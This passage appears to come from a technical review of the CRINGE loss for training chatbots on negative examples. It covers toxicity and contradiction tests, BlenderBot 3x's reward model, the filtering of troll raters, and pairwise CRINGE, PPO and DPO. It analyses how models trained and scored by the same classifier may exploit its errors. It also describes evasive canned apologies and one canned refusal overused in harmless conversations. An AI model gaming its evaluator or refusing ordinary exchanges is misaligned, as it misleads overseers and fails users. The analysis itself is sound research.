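Using the same classifier in a method and in its evaluation does not guarantee a high score. Arora and colleagues' reranker also chose replies with the classifier that later judged them, but it reached only 74.6%, according to their paper's appendix. For about a quarter of the prompts, the model apparently generated no acceptable reply for the reranker to choose. Further training does not have this limit, because it changes which replies the model writes. This makes it more effective, but also better at exploiting the classifier's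 errors.

Even in the first round, the classifier was not fully independent of the models, because Arora and colleagues had trained it on the same safety datasets the models learned from. If the people who labelled those datasets had overlooked a certain kind of sarcasm, for instance, both the model and the classifier would tend to treat it as harmless.

Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeated the safety evaluation with Perspective, a web service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They used it through Safety Bench, a set of chatbot tests introduced in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021). Safety Bench counts a reply as toxic if its score is above 0.5.

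Perspective accepts more replies than the trained classifier, including 77.2% of the plain model's. With Perspective, the gap between unlikelihood and single-round CRINGE shrinks from 7.8 points to 3.7, but the ratio hardly changes. One round of CRINGE produced about 40% as many rejected replies as unlikelihood by either measure (5.5% against 13.3% with the classifier, and 2.5% against 6.2% with Perspective). CRINGE's advantage over unlikelihood therefore holds with both classifiers.

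The second round of CRINGE training also helped on the test prompts, where the share of replies that Perspective rejected fell from 2.5% to 0.1%. Two-round CRINGE led DIRECTOR on the validation prompts, with 99.6% of replies accepted against 97.7%, but on the test prompts Perspective accepted every DIRECTOR reply. No other method's score changed by more than 1.5 points between the two sets, so DIRECTOR's 100.0% may be partly luck.

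*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* tested Perspective on 500 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and Perspective caught only 34.6% of the unsafe ones. A safety classifier trained on dialogue caught 49.3%, but a larger share of the messages it flagged were safe. Those messages tend to be subtle, and replies to crude Wikipedia insults may be easier to judge. Still, if two detectors miss many unsafe messages, both can give a score near 100% even when some replies are unsafe.

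The Perspective check will be impossible to repeat after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the service. The closure also affects many other results, since *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models.

### Apologies and changes of subject

Adolphs and colleagues show replies to three toxic prompts, and all three CRINGE replies begin with "I'm sorry". In one prompt, the writer expresses hatred of some unnamed people and hopes they die. The plain model replied that it would rather see them "go out with a bang". The CRINGE model replied that it was sorry to hear that and followed with a question about hobbies that might take the writer's mind off it. DIRECTOR gave almost the same reply.

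The other two prompts are insults or obscenities. The CRINGE model replied to one by saying it was sorry the writer felt that way and offering to talk. It replied to the other with the same apology, asked whether the writer had any pets and mentioned that it had a cat. DIRECTOR answered the same prompt with an obscene insult.

These replies are polite, but they hardly respond to the prompt. This matters little if the prompt is only an insult, but more if someone makes a false and hateful claim that the model could dispute, or describes a plan to hurt a particular person. "I'm sorry to hear that" can sound like sympathy for someone who has just wished other people dead. Arora and colleagues had also found DIRECTOR's replies sometimes generic or off-topic, though they thought this might be a good strategy against toxic prompts.

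Neither measure in the experiment can show whether the model answers toxic prompts with a standard apology. The classifier counts such an apology as safe, and F1 would fall only if the model also used it in the friendly ConvAI2 conversations. A better test would have had people judge whether each reply to a toxic prompt was both safe and relevant.

The second round could make such formulas more common. Once the classifier accepts an apology, the model is trained to imitate it, whether or not it fits the prompt. The minimum length of 20 tokens may also have contributed, because the model could not give a short refusal and had to keep writing. Three printed examples are too few to tell how often any of this happened.

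### Contradictions

The second experiment used DECODE, a dataset of conversations in which people had labelled replies as contradictory or not. The models trained on these labels, Reddit, and Blended Skill Talk, a group of dialogue datasets that includes ConvAI2. This probably explains why the plain model's F1 was higher here (18.0) than in the safety experiment (15.9). A different classifier, again from Arora and colleagues, judged whether each reply was consistent with the conversation.

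| Method | Judged consistent | F1 on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Reranker | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| FUDGE | 88.0% | 16.3 |
| PACER | 91.5% | 17.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR shared | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| Sigmoid | 93.8% | 18.9 |
| DIRECTOR | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 96.5% | 18.4 |

The methods' results are much closer than in the safety experiment. The classifier found contradictions in 20.7% of the plain model's replies. Unlikelihood training reduced this to 7.7%, one round of CRINGE to 4.7%, and two rounds to 3.5%.

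Adolphs and colleagues call the improvement from the second round significant, but they report no significance test for either experiment. The improvement is 1.2 points, and with 1,000 prompts, again a made-up number, its standard error would be about 0.9. Single-round CRINGE leads DIRECTOR by only 0.6 points. Its 3.0-point lead over unlikelihood would be nearly three standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which could easily change a score by another point.

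The second round probably has the same problem here, with one classifier both labelling and scoring replies. Adolphs and colleagues state this only for the safety experiment, but their general procedure uses a classifier trained on the original labels, and the classifier that scored this test was trained on DECODE. They also report no separate check like the one with Perspective, so the contradiction scores depend on a single classifier. However, the gain from the second round is so small that there is less to explain.

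The printed replies are again evasive. In one conversation, the model plays a speaker who is about to visit Las Vegas and can't wait to gamble. The other person hopes the speaker won't spend too much time gambling. The plain model contradicted its role by replying that it didn't really gamble much. CRINGE avoided the contradiction, giving the same reply after one round and after two. It said that was a good way to look at it and asked what the other person did in their free time.

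In another conversation, the speaker has admitted he was in jail for stealing a pack of gum, and the other person asks what he did last time. The plain model said that it went to the store and bought some gum. After two rounds, the CRINGE model began "I stole...", broke off to say that it had got in trouble, and asked what the other person did. This reply fits the story better, but it doesn't answer the question.

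A model that makes few definite claims will seldom contradict itself, and the classifier does not penalise vagueness. F1 is particularly unlikely to expose this habit, because the strangers in ConvAI2 are getting to know each other, so questions about work and free time are normal. CRINGE may not have created the habit, since the plain model also ended its reply about the gum by asking what the other person liked to do in their free time.

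The unlikelihood model's replies show a different weakness of the measure. In a conversation about traffic, where the speakers wish they could fly, it said that it would be nice "to take off and land at the same time". This makes no sense, but it doesn't contradict anything said earlier. CRINGE after two rounds gave a better answer, saying that flying would be peaceful and relaxing, and then asked what the other person did for work.

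On the validation data, Adolphs and colleagues found that the second round made replies to the DECODE prompts slightly more consistent but lowered F1 on the ordinary conversations in ConvAI2. That drop doesn't appear in the test results, where F1 is 18.4 after either round. DIRECTOR's gain in consistency came with a lower F1, 17.4 compared with the plain model's 18.0. The sigmoid model had the highest F1 but was 1.5 points less consistent than single-round CRINGE. Since a fixed string of common words can score 20.5, these F1 differences are too small to show which model people would rather talk to.

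## Learning from user ratings in FITS and BlenderBot 3x

Toxicity and contradiction are narrow faults that a classifier can learn to recognise. But a user may dislike a chatbot's reply because it is rude, false, off topic or dull, and a "bad" label does not show which. Adolphs and colleagues tested the CRINGE loss on general ratings of this kind in their third experiment. A larger Meta team then used it on ratings from the public users of BlenderBot 3.

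### Conversations with paid raters

The data for the third experiment came from FITS, short for Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues collected about 22,000 conversations between paid crowdworkers in the United States and chatbots, most of which could search the internet. The workers first invented over a thousand tasks, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. In each conversation, a worker tried to complete one of these tasks with the bot's help and marked every reply as satisfactory or not. After a bad reply, the worker supplied a correction, such as a better search query or answer, and the conversation continued with the correction in place.

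The workers rated about 55% of the replies good, so FITS has nearly as many bad examples as good ones. Adolphs and colleagues used both kinds to fine-tune BlenderBot 2, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that reads search results before it replies. They then compared each model's replies with human ones on 1,453 test prompts about topics in the training data, 1,366 about new topics, and 684 validation prompts.

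The human replies were probably the better answers that workers wrote after a bot had failed, because FITS contains 1,493, 1,372 and 714 such answers in the three groups, almost the same as the numbers of human replies. If so, the test covers exactly the points where an earlier chatbot gave a bad reply.

The table gives F1 and each model's perplexity on the human replies. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives each token of the human reply a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The averages are weighted by the number of prompts and include the validation prompts.

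| Method | F1, known topics | F1, new topics | F1, average | Perplexity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| Reranker | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.0 | – |
| DIRECTOR | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| DIRECTOR shared | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

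CRINGE scores only 0.3 points higher than unlikelihood on average. Unlikelihood is 0.1 points ahead on new topics and has slightly better perplexity. The FITS results therefore give little reason to prefer one loss to the other.

The second round left average F1 unchanged, with gains on known topics and losses on new ones. Perplexity rose from 9.5 to 10.8, so the model gave each token of a human reply about 12% less probability on average. On new topics it rose from 9.6 to 11.6, whereas BlenderBot 2 had started at 9.3 before any training on FITS. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the topics it had seen. This is plausible because the second round adds the model's replies to existing training prompts but no new topics. Training on its own replies may also have made the model assign less probability to the way people phrase things.

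### How much the bad examples helped

The improvement from 14.9 to 17.8 is the combined effect of good and bad examples. Adolphs and colleagues did not report a model trained on the good FITS replies alone, which would have separated the two effects. The closest comparison is a version of BlenderBot 2 that Xu and colleagues trained on the workers' better answers and, optionally, on bot replies that workers had approved. Its F1 was 15.5 on known topics and 17.0 on new ones, which is 2.0 and 1.4 points below single-round CRINGE. This suggests that the bad examples helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the two papers may not have used the same good examples.

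Small differences in F1 are also a poor guide to which replies people prefer. Xu and colleagues had workers talk to several of their models. The workers rated 40.3% of the replies good for the model trained on better answers and 37.8% for DIRECTOR trained on good/bad labels, although DIRECTOR had the higher F1 on both known and new topics. The original BlenderBot 2, without either kind of training, got 33.2% and also had a lower F1 than both. The CRINGE models have only automatic scores.

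The sample replies show both the improvement and its limits. When a user asked for the best studio monitors (loudspeakers for recording work), BlenderBot 2 asked what music the user liked. Both CRINGE models recommended the Yamaha HS8, which is first in the human's list. Another user wanted a destination that few people visit. After two rounds of training, the CRINGE model had learned to answer the question instead of asking another, but it wrongly suggested Rome, London, Venice and Santorini as "non-tourist destinations".

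### Ratings from the public

BlenderBot 3's users, unlike the FITS workers, were not paid and could ignore the rating buttons. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes over 353,000 of their conversations, with 155,000 instances of feedback, and a new model trained on them, BlenderBot 3x. The experiments used the 227,637 conversations that took place before mid-November 2022. Users rated fewer than one in 20 of the bot's messages in these conversations.

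About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or held what the researchers call adversarial conversations, for example to test what the bot could be made to say. That estimate depends on a somewhat arbitrary rule that a conversation is adversarial if a safety classifier flags more than 5% of its messages. By this rule, 26% of the conversations were adversarial, but with a 1% threshold, 47% would have been.

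To check the ratings, the researchers showed samples of the messages to crowdworkers, three for each message, and took the majority verdict.

| User's reaction to the bot's reply | Number of replies | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Disliked, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
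| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers called about 49% of the disliked replies good, after weighting each category by its number of replies. Agreement was much higher in the earlier check on a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, where crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes. A dislike is still informative, because 82.5% of the unrated replies were good. But if the CRINGE loss used the dislikes directly, about half of the replies it penalised would be ones that crowdworkers considered good.

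The users were not necessarily wrong in all these cases, since the person who asked a question knows best whether the answer was useful. The researchers take the disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to judge conversation, and deliberate sabotage seems to explain little of it. Of the replies that users disliked as nonsensical, crowdworkers rated 48.2% as good in adversarial conversations and 54.4% in standard ones, so hostile users' ratings were no less accurate in this category. They were somewhat less accurate for replies disliked as inappropriate, where the figures were 50.0% and 44.0% respectively.

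Even honest ratings can be consistently biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in commercial use, found that users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore scored long answers higher than useful questions. The researchers stopped using its predictions as a direct training target and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

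### Removing unreliable raters

Users who give false ratings on purpose will probably do so more than once. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this idea to clean the data in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, including with methods that judge whole users.

1. Divide the rated messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and have it predict the missing ratings.
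3. For each user, calculate the share of ratings that differ from the predictions.
4. If that share exceeds a chosen threshold, discard all of the user's ratings.

If a user rated ten replies and the classifier disagrees with seven of the ratings, a threshold of one half removes all ten ratings, including the three the classifier agreed with. It would also remove a user with honest but unusual tastes.

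Ju and colleagues tested several methods on small artificial datasets in which half the users were "trolls" who reversed 80% of their labels. A safety classifier trained on the raw data made errors on 31% of clean test messages. Removing suspicious users entirely reduced this to 23%, and also removing suspicious ratings from the remaining users reduced it to 12%. The methods failed against trolls who wrote only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. With these trolls, removing suspicious users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%.

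For BlenderBot 3x, the researchers chose the method that removes whole users. This raised the accuracy of the classifier trained on public ratings only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%.

### Training the reward model

That classifier was an early version of the BlenderBot 3x reward model, which labels a reply as good or bad in place of a person. It has about 400 million parameters. The researchers trained versions of it on the 94,428 public ratings, on 22,928 crowdworker labels and on combinations of the two. They tested these versions on messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed, and on a standard set of safe and unsafe messages.

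| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public ratings without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and cleaned public ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, public ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

A small number of careful labels was more useful for training a reward model than all the public ratings. On the validation data, a model trained on only 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5%, against 80.7% for one trained on the public ratings. With ten times as many crowdworker labels it reached 88.8%, and adding the public ratings raised this by 0.1 points. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. A test of how well the model predicts what users like might have favoured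 the public ratings.

Later work also combines the two sources. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) predicts which replies Meta AI chatbot users will mark with a "Love" reaction, and balances these predictions against separate models of helpfulness and safety. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate how often noisy ones are wrong, which generally can't be determined from the noisy labels alone.

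The researchers used the last version in the table for most of their experiments, giving up a little general accuracy for much better recognition of unsafe messages. Even at 87.5% accuracy, the reward model's errors affect good and bad labels very differently. Suppose that 830 of 1,000 replies are good, roughly the share that crowdworkers found in BlenderBot 3's conversations, and that the reward model mislabels 12.5% of the good replies and 12.5% of the bad ones.

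| | Labelled good | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| 830 good replies | 726 | 104 |
| 170 bad replies | 21 | 149 |

Only 3% of the replies labelled good are actually bad, while 41% of those labelled bad are actually good. The true error rates may differ between the two groups, and harder messages would produce more errors than the test did. Still, when most replies are good, even an accurate reward model gives much cleaner positive examples than negative ones, so CRINGE would train on much noisier data than cross-entropy.

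A reward model can also learn from signals other than ratings. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the published BlenderBot conversations but ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained classifiers to predict how users would respond to a reply, then used them to choose among 20 candidate replies from the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot. When they favoured replies likely to get an answer of at least 20 words, crowdworkers preferred the chosen reply to the original model's 12 percentage points more often than the reverse. Favouring replies likely to get any answer did not help, and it raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%. Favouring replies likely to get joyful answers of at least five words gave a lead of 9.5 points and halved the controversial share. Pang and colleagues suggested the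 CRINGE loss as another way to use such signals but did not try it.

### Good replies, bad replies and a second round

The most useful test of CRINGE on public data compares several ways of training the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. Users had rated only a few of the bot's replies in the collected conversations, so the researchers used the reward model to label the replies.

They measured the share of new replies that the reward model classified as good, and F1 against replies written by members of the research lab. From the third row on, each row adds the named data to the public datasets in the second row.

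| Training data added | Loss on bad replies | Reward-model score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot 3) | – | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | CRINGE | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All human messages | – | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All bot replies | – | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot replies with raw user ratings | CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot replies labelled by a reward model trained on user ratings only | CRINGE | 89.5% | 16.78 |
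| Good bot replies only, chosen by the main reward model | – | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad bot replies, labelled by the main reward model | CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | CRINGE | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The public datasets included bad examples from FITS and from DECODE, the contradiction dataset used in the 2022 experiments. Training on these examples with CRINGE did not help with BlenderBot 3's real users. The researchers suspect that the conversations in the datasets were too different from those with real users. If so, the gains in the 2022 tests may depend heavily on the training and test prompts being similar.

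Raw user ratings produced the lowest F1 in the table, well below that of the original model. Labels from a reward model trained on the same kind of ratings worked much better. The reward model may have smoothed out inconsistent ratings, but it also labeled many previously unlabeled replies, and the experiment does not show which mattered more.

The most informative comparison for CRINGE is between training on good replies alone and training on both good and bad replies. Training on selected good replies raised the reward-model score by 7.0 points over the baseline, and adding the bad replies raised it by another 0.1 points. By this measure, nearly all of the improvement in the first round came from imitating good replies.

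F1, by contrast, was highest with both kinds of replies, at 17.48, compared with 16.64 with good replies only and 16.52 for the original model. The bad replies may therefore have improved something that the reward model doesn't measure. But a rise of 0.84 in F1 is modest, and the FITS results show that F1 can rank two models differently from human judges. The researchers used human judges only for the full-size model, so the disagreement can't be settled directly.

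No row in the table uses unlikelihood or any other loss on the same bad replies. Even if the whole gain in F1 is real, it shows that bad examples can help, but not that contrasting each negative token with a sampled alternative is the best way to use them.

The second round produced a larger increase in the reward-model score, from 90.4% to 94.5%. As in the earlier safety test, the reward model both labelled the new training replies and scored the result. The researchers did not try a second round with good replies only, so some or all of the gain may have come from imitating more replies that the reward model prefers.

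### Unsafe replies and canned answers

Training on general feedback did not make the model safer. In the most adversarial conversations, a safety classifier rated 64.2% of the original 3-billion-parameter model's replies as safe, but only 59.8% after one round of CRINGE training on good and bad replies. The researchers suggest this happened because the reward model judges many qualities besides safety and may label some unsafe replies as good.

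They then tried to make this CRINGE model safer. The most direct method was to use unsafe bot replies from the collected conversations as further negative examples. Another was to pair the prompts that led to those replies with a canned reply, saying that the subject is sensitive and suggesting a change of topic, and train on it as a good response with ordinary cross-entropy. The deployed system already substituted a similar reply when its safety classifier detected a problem, as *BlenderBot 3* describes. The new training was meant to make the language model produce the reply on its own.

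| Safety training added to the CRINGE model | Reward-model score | F1 | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as negatives | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| One canned reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned replies, with CRINGE against them in harmless contexts | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
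| Both of the above, plus unsafe replies as negatives | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

Using unsafe replies as negatives improved safety in the most adversarial conversations by only five points, and the reward-model score fell by 19. The researchers found that the model too often produced incoherent text. They think it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, because the CRINGE examples covered only what not to say.

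The loss also relies on the model to supply good alternatives, which may be scarce in a hostile conversation. The loss had done well on toxic prompts in 2022, but those tests used a different model and different data, and evaluated general conversation only by F1 on ConvAI2.

Canned replies solved the safety problem immediately, but the model used a single fixed reply so often, even in harmless conversations, that the reward-model score fell to 39.7%. The researchers then varied the wording and inserted a name or subject from the user's last message. This brought the score back to 87.7%, though F1 was still almost two points lower than before the safety training.

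CRINGE helped with the remaining problem. The researchers added harmless prompts paired with a canned reply labeled as bad. The reward-model score returned to 90.4% and F1 rose from 15.59 to 17.18, without making the model less safe in hostile conversations. The loss suited this problem because the model was clearly inclined to give the canned reply, and an ordinary answer was probably among its next choices. The labels were also likely to be more accurate, because a canned refusal is wrong in almost any harmless context.

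With the canned replies in place, training on unsafe replies as negatives no longer did much damage, lowering the reward-model score by 1.6 points. It also had little room to improve safety, which rose from 99.6% to 99.8% in the most adversarial conversations.

The near-perfect safety scores call for some caution. The classifier that scored the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples for training, and it would rate a canned change of subject as safe. The 99.4% score shows that the model learned to change the subject in hostile conversations, but it doesn't measure how often that was the best response. Changing the subject may be the wrong response when someone in a heated conversation asks a reasonable question.

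### The full-size model

To build BlenderBot 3x, the researchers started again from OPT-175B, the 175-billion-parameter language model they had used for BlenderBot 3. They trained it in three rounds on the original dialogue tasks and the new public data, using CRINGE on the bad replies. They labelled the data with both the reward model and the updated safety classifier. They also discarded good examples from users who had written unsafe messages, and corrected faults such as missing capital letters.

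Before the second round, the researchers examined the model's mistakes and found that the reward model missed some of them, particularly repeated phrases and bad punctuation. They added simple rules to catch these, and accepted a good or bad label only if its estimated probability was above 80%. The missed mistakes are direct evidence that the reward model's score could rise while faults a person would notice remained.

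For the final test, each version of the chatbot wrote replies in 213 conversations that had not been used to train the reward model. Crowdworkers then rated the replies.

| Model | Good | Nonsensical | Off topic | Ignores the last message | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 88.7% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 90.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
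| CRINGE, three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. This is stronger evidence than the automatic scores, because the crowdworkers' judgments did not depend on the reward model. If each conversation counts as one independent rating, the overall gain of 9.1 points is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The gain from each round is less than one and a half standard errors, so we can be less sure that every round helped. These estimates are probably conservative, since some published error rates are as low as 0.2%, which suggests the workers rated more than 213 replies per model.

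The first round reduced off-topic replies but increased nonsensical ones. Nonsensical replies didn't fall below their original level until the third round. The rules for repetition and punctuation and the stricter threshold for labels may have contributed to this drop, since both were introduced after the first round.

Members of the public also liked the new model better. Over 957 conversations on the website, they gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's. Thumbs down fell only from 1.63% to 1.40%, or by about 13 messages if each model took part in half of the conversations and wrote the usual 12 messages in each. Unlike the crowdworkers, users called the new model nonsensical or repetitive slightly more often than the old one, but these complaints were too rare for a firm conclusion.

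The human evaluation compares two complete training procedures. BlenderBot 3x had new conversations, a reward model to select the good ones, cleaner text, extra rules and the CRINGE loss. No full-size model was trained for three rounds on good replies alone. In the smaller model, good replies accounted for nearly all of the first-round gain in the reward-model score, so it would be a mistake to credit the loss with most of the 9.1 points.

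Changing the underlying language model made about as much difference. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama, a newer family of Meta models, on BlenderBot 3's original tasks. The version with 65 billion parameters gave good replies 75.8% of the time, 9.5 percentage points below BlenderBot 3. The researchers suggest this was partly because Llama's training data emphasized dialogue less, though the model was also smaller.

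The 213 test conversations were all considered safe, so the 94.4% does not cover the hostile exchanges that made the public data difficult. The detailed safety tests were run on the 3-billion-parameter models and scored by a classifier.

Users' hostility toward a chatbot also depends on the setting. Before the release, the researchers attracted a small group of users through advertisements, and these users were much less adversarial. After the launch drew press coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. A reward model trained on those conversations, and a threshold for unreliable raters chosen for them, might work poorly for a different group of users.

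## How the pairwise version uses preferences between two responses

The labels in the BlenderBot experiments marked each reply as good or bad on its own. Data for training assistants more often records which of two responses to the same prompt people prefer. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* adapted the CRINGE loss to such pairs, in which the preferred response is the winner and the other the loser.

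### What good and bad labels leave out

The simplest way to use a pair, which the researchers tested as a baseline, is to label the winner good and the loser bad, then train with binary CRINGE. But "A is better than B" doesn't mean that A is good or that B is bad. If both responses name Rome as the capital of Italy and A adds a useful detail, binary CRINGE penalises every token of B, even though B is correct. If both are wrong, it trains the model to imitate the less bad one.

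Many pairs are also close in quality, but labeling one response good and the other bad treats a narrow, disputed preference the same as an obvious one. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark later used to test the pairwise loss, crowdworkers had to choose between two responses and could not call a tie. A single worker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

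When a prompt has more than two responses, the same response can be labelled good in one pair and bad in another. In one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) generated four completions of each movie-review opening and paired them in all six possible ways. The second-best completion wins two of its pairs and loses one, so binary CRINGE would train the model both to produce it and to avoid it.

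Because binary CRINGE splits the pair, it also ignores whether the model already ranks the two responses correctly, and trains on a pair the model has already learned as if it were new. The pairwise version fixes only this problem, by changing how much each pair counts. It still imitates the winner and penalises every token of the loser, even if both responses are good.

### Weighting a pair by its margin

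The margin compares the model's probabilities for the two responses to a prompt x:

M = log p(winner | x) − log p(loser | x)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token can add up to a large margin. A margin of −20 means that the model is about 485 million times as likely to write the loser as the winner, but if both responses have 100 tokens, the loser's tokens are on average only 1.22 times as probable as the winner's.

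The loss turns the margin into a weight between 0 and 1, called the gate:

g = σ((b − M) / τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss on the pair is

g × (cross-entropy on the winner + α × CRINGE loss on the loser)

The expression in brackets is the binary loss. The gate is close to 1 when the model gives the loser a much higher probability than the winner, and close to 0 when the reverse is true. The bias b is the margin at which the gate equals one half, and the temperature τ controls how gradually it closes. The researchers also tried a hard margin, which applies the binary loss in full if M is at most b and not at all otherwise.

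The table shows the weight of a pair with b = −10.

| Margin M | Soft gate, τ = 10 | Soft gate, τ = 1 | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |

The researchers said the gate was meant to stop training on a pair once the winner is much more likely than the loser, so that the model's capacity goes to closer pairs. A bias of −10 stops training much earlier than that. The gate is already half closed when the model is 22,000 times as likely to write the loser as the winner, and with τ = 1 it is almost fully closed by the time the two responses are equally likely.

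These are the settings they used on AlpacaFarm. In the last row, language models took the place of the crowdworkers who chose the winners.

| Loss | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 |
| Hard margin | α = 0.005, b = −10 | α = 0.01, b = 10 |
| Pairwise CRINGE | α = 0.01, b = −10, τ = 10 | α = 0.005, b = −10, τ = 1 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, simulated preferences | α = 0.005, b = 0, τ = 10 | α = 0.01, b = −10, τ = 1 |

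They found that τ had to be of the right magnitude and that b mattered somewhat less.

### Two paths for the gradient

Write B for the binary loss, so that the pairwise loss is g × B. Both factors depend on the model's weights. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to those weights, the product rule gives

g ∇B + B ∇g

The derivative of the sigmoid is g(1 − g), and the gate contains the margin multiplied by −1/τ. The full gradient is therefore

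g ∇B − (g(1 − g) / τ) B ∇M

The first term is the gradient of binary CRINGE, scaled by g. The second comes from the gate. Training moves against the gradient, so the second term raises the margin, with weight g(1 − g)B / τ, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely.

The factor g(1 − g) is largest at M = b, where it equals 1/4, and falls towards zero on both sides. The hard gate is flat on either side of its step, so no gradient passes through it, and hard-margin CRINGE is binary CRINGE applied to the pairs that pass the filter.

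The second path lowers a losing token's probability differently from the CRINGE term. It reverses the cross-entropy update, so the logit of a token with probability p falls in proportion to 1 − p, and the other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. It therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely, and it doesn't sample an alternative token to promote.

Without a limit, this kind of push can ruin a model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's, with no weight that depends on the pair. On summarisation, the model produced long strings of the word "when", which they attribute to the unconstrained minimisation. They call this baseline "unlikelihood", although it minimises log p directly instead of using the −log(1 − p) penalty described earlier. In Pairwise CRINGE, the gate limits the push by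 reducing the weight of the second path as the margin grows.

### PPO, DPO and the KL penalty

The main alternatives for pairwise data in 2023 were PPO and DPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for reinforcement learning in general and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. To apply it to a language model, researchers first train a reward model on the pairs. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer the winner with probability

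σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the reward model's score. The language model then writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of choices that led to better scores than expected.

PPO makes several updates from each batch of responses, which could easily change the model too much, so it clips the objective. Once a choice has become, say, 20% more likely than when the model wrote the batch, making it even more likely brings no further benefit. On the robot tasks, the best clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

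Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still take the model a long way. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, so researchers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

β × log(p(response) / p_SFT(response))

Here p_SFT is the probability under the SFT model that training started from. The average of the log ratio over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models differ and is zero if they agree exactly. For example, if the SFT model gives two possible responses probabilities of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37.

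DPO aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For a given reward r, the best model under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to p_ref × exp(r / β), where p_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(p / p_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

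That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking minus the logarithm gives the DPO loss:

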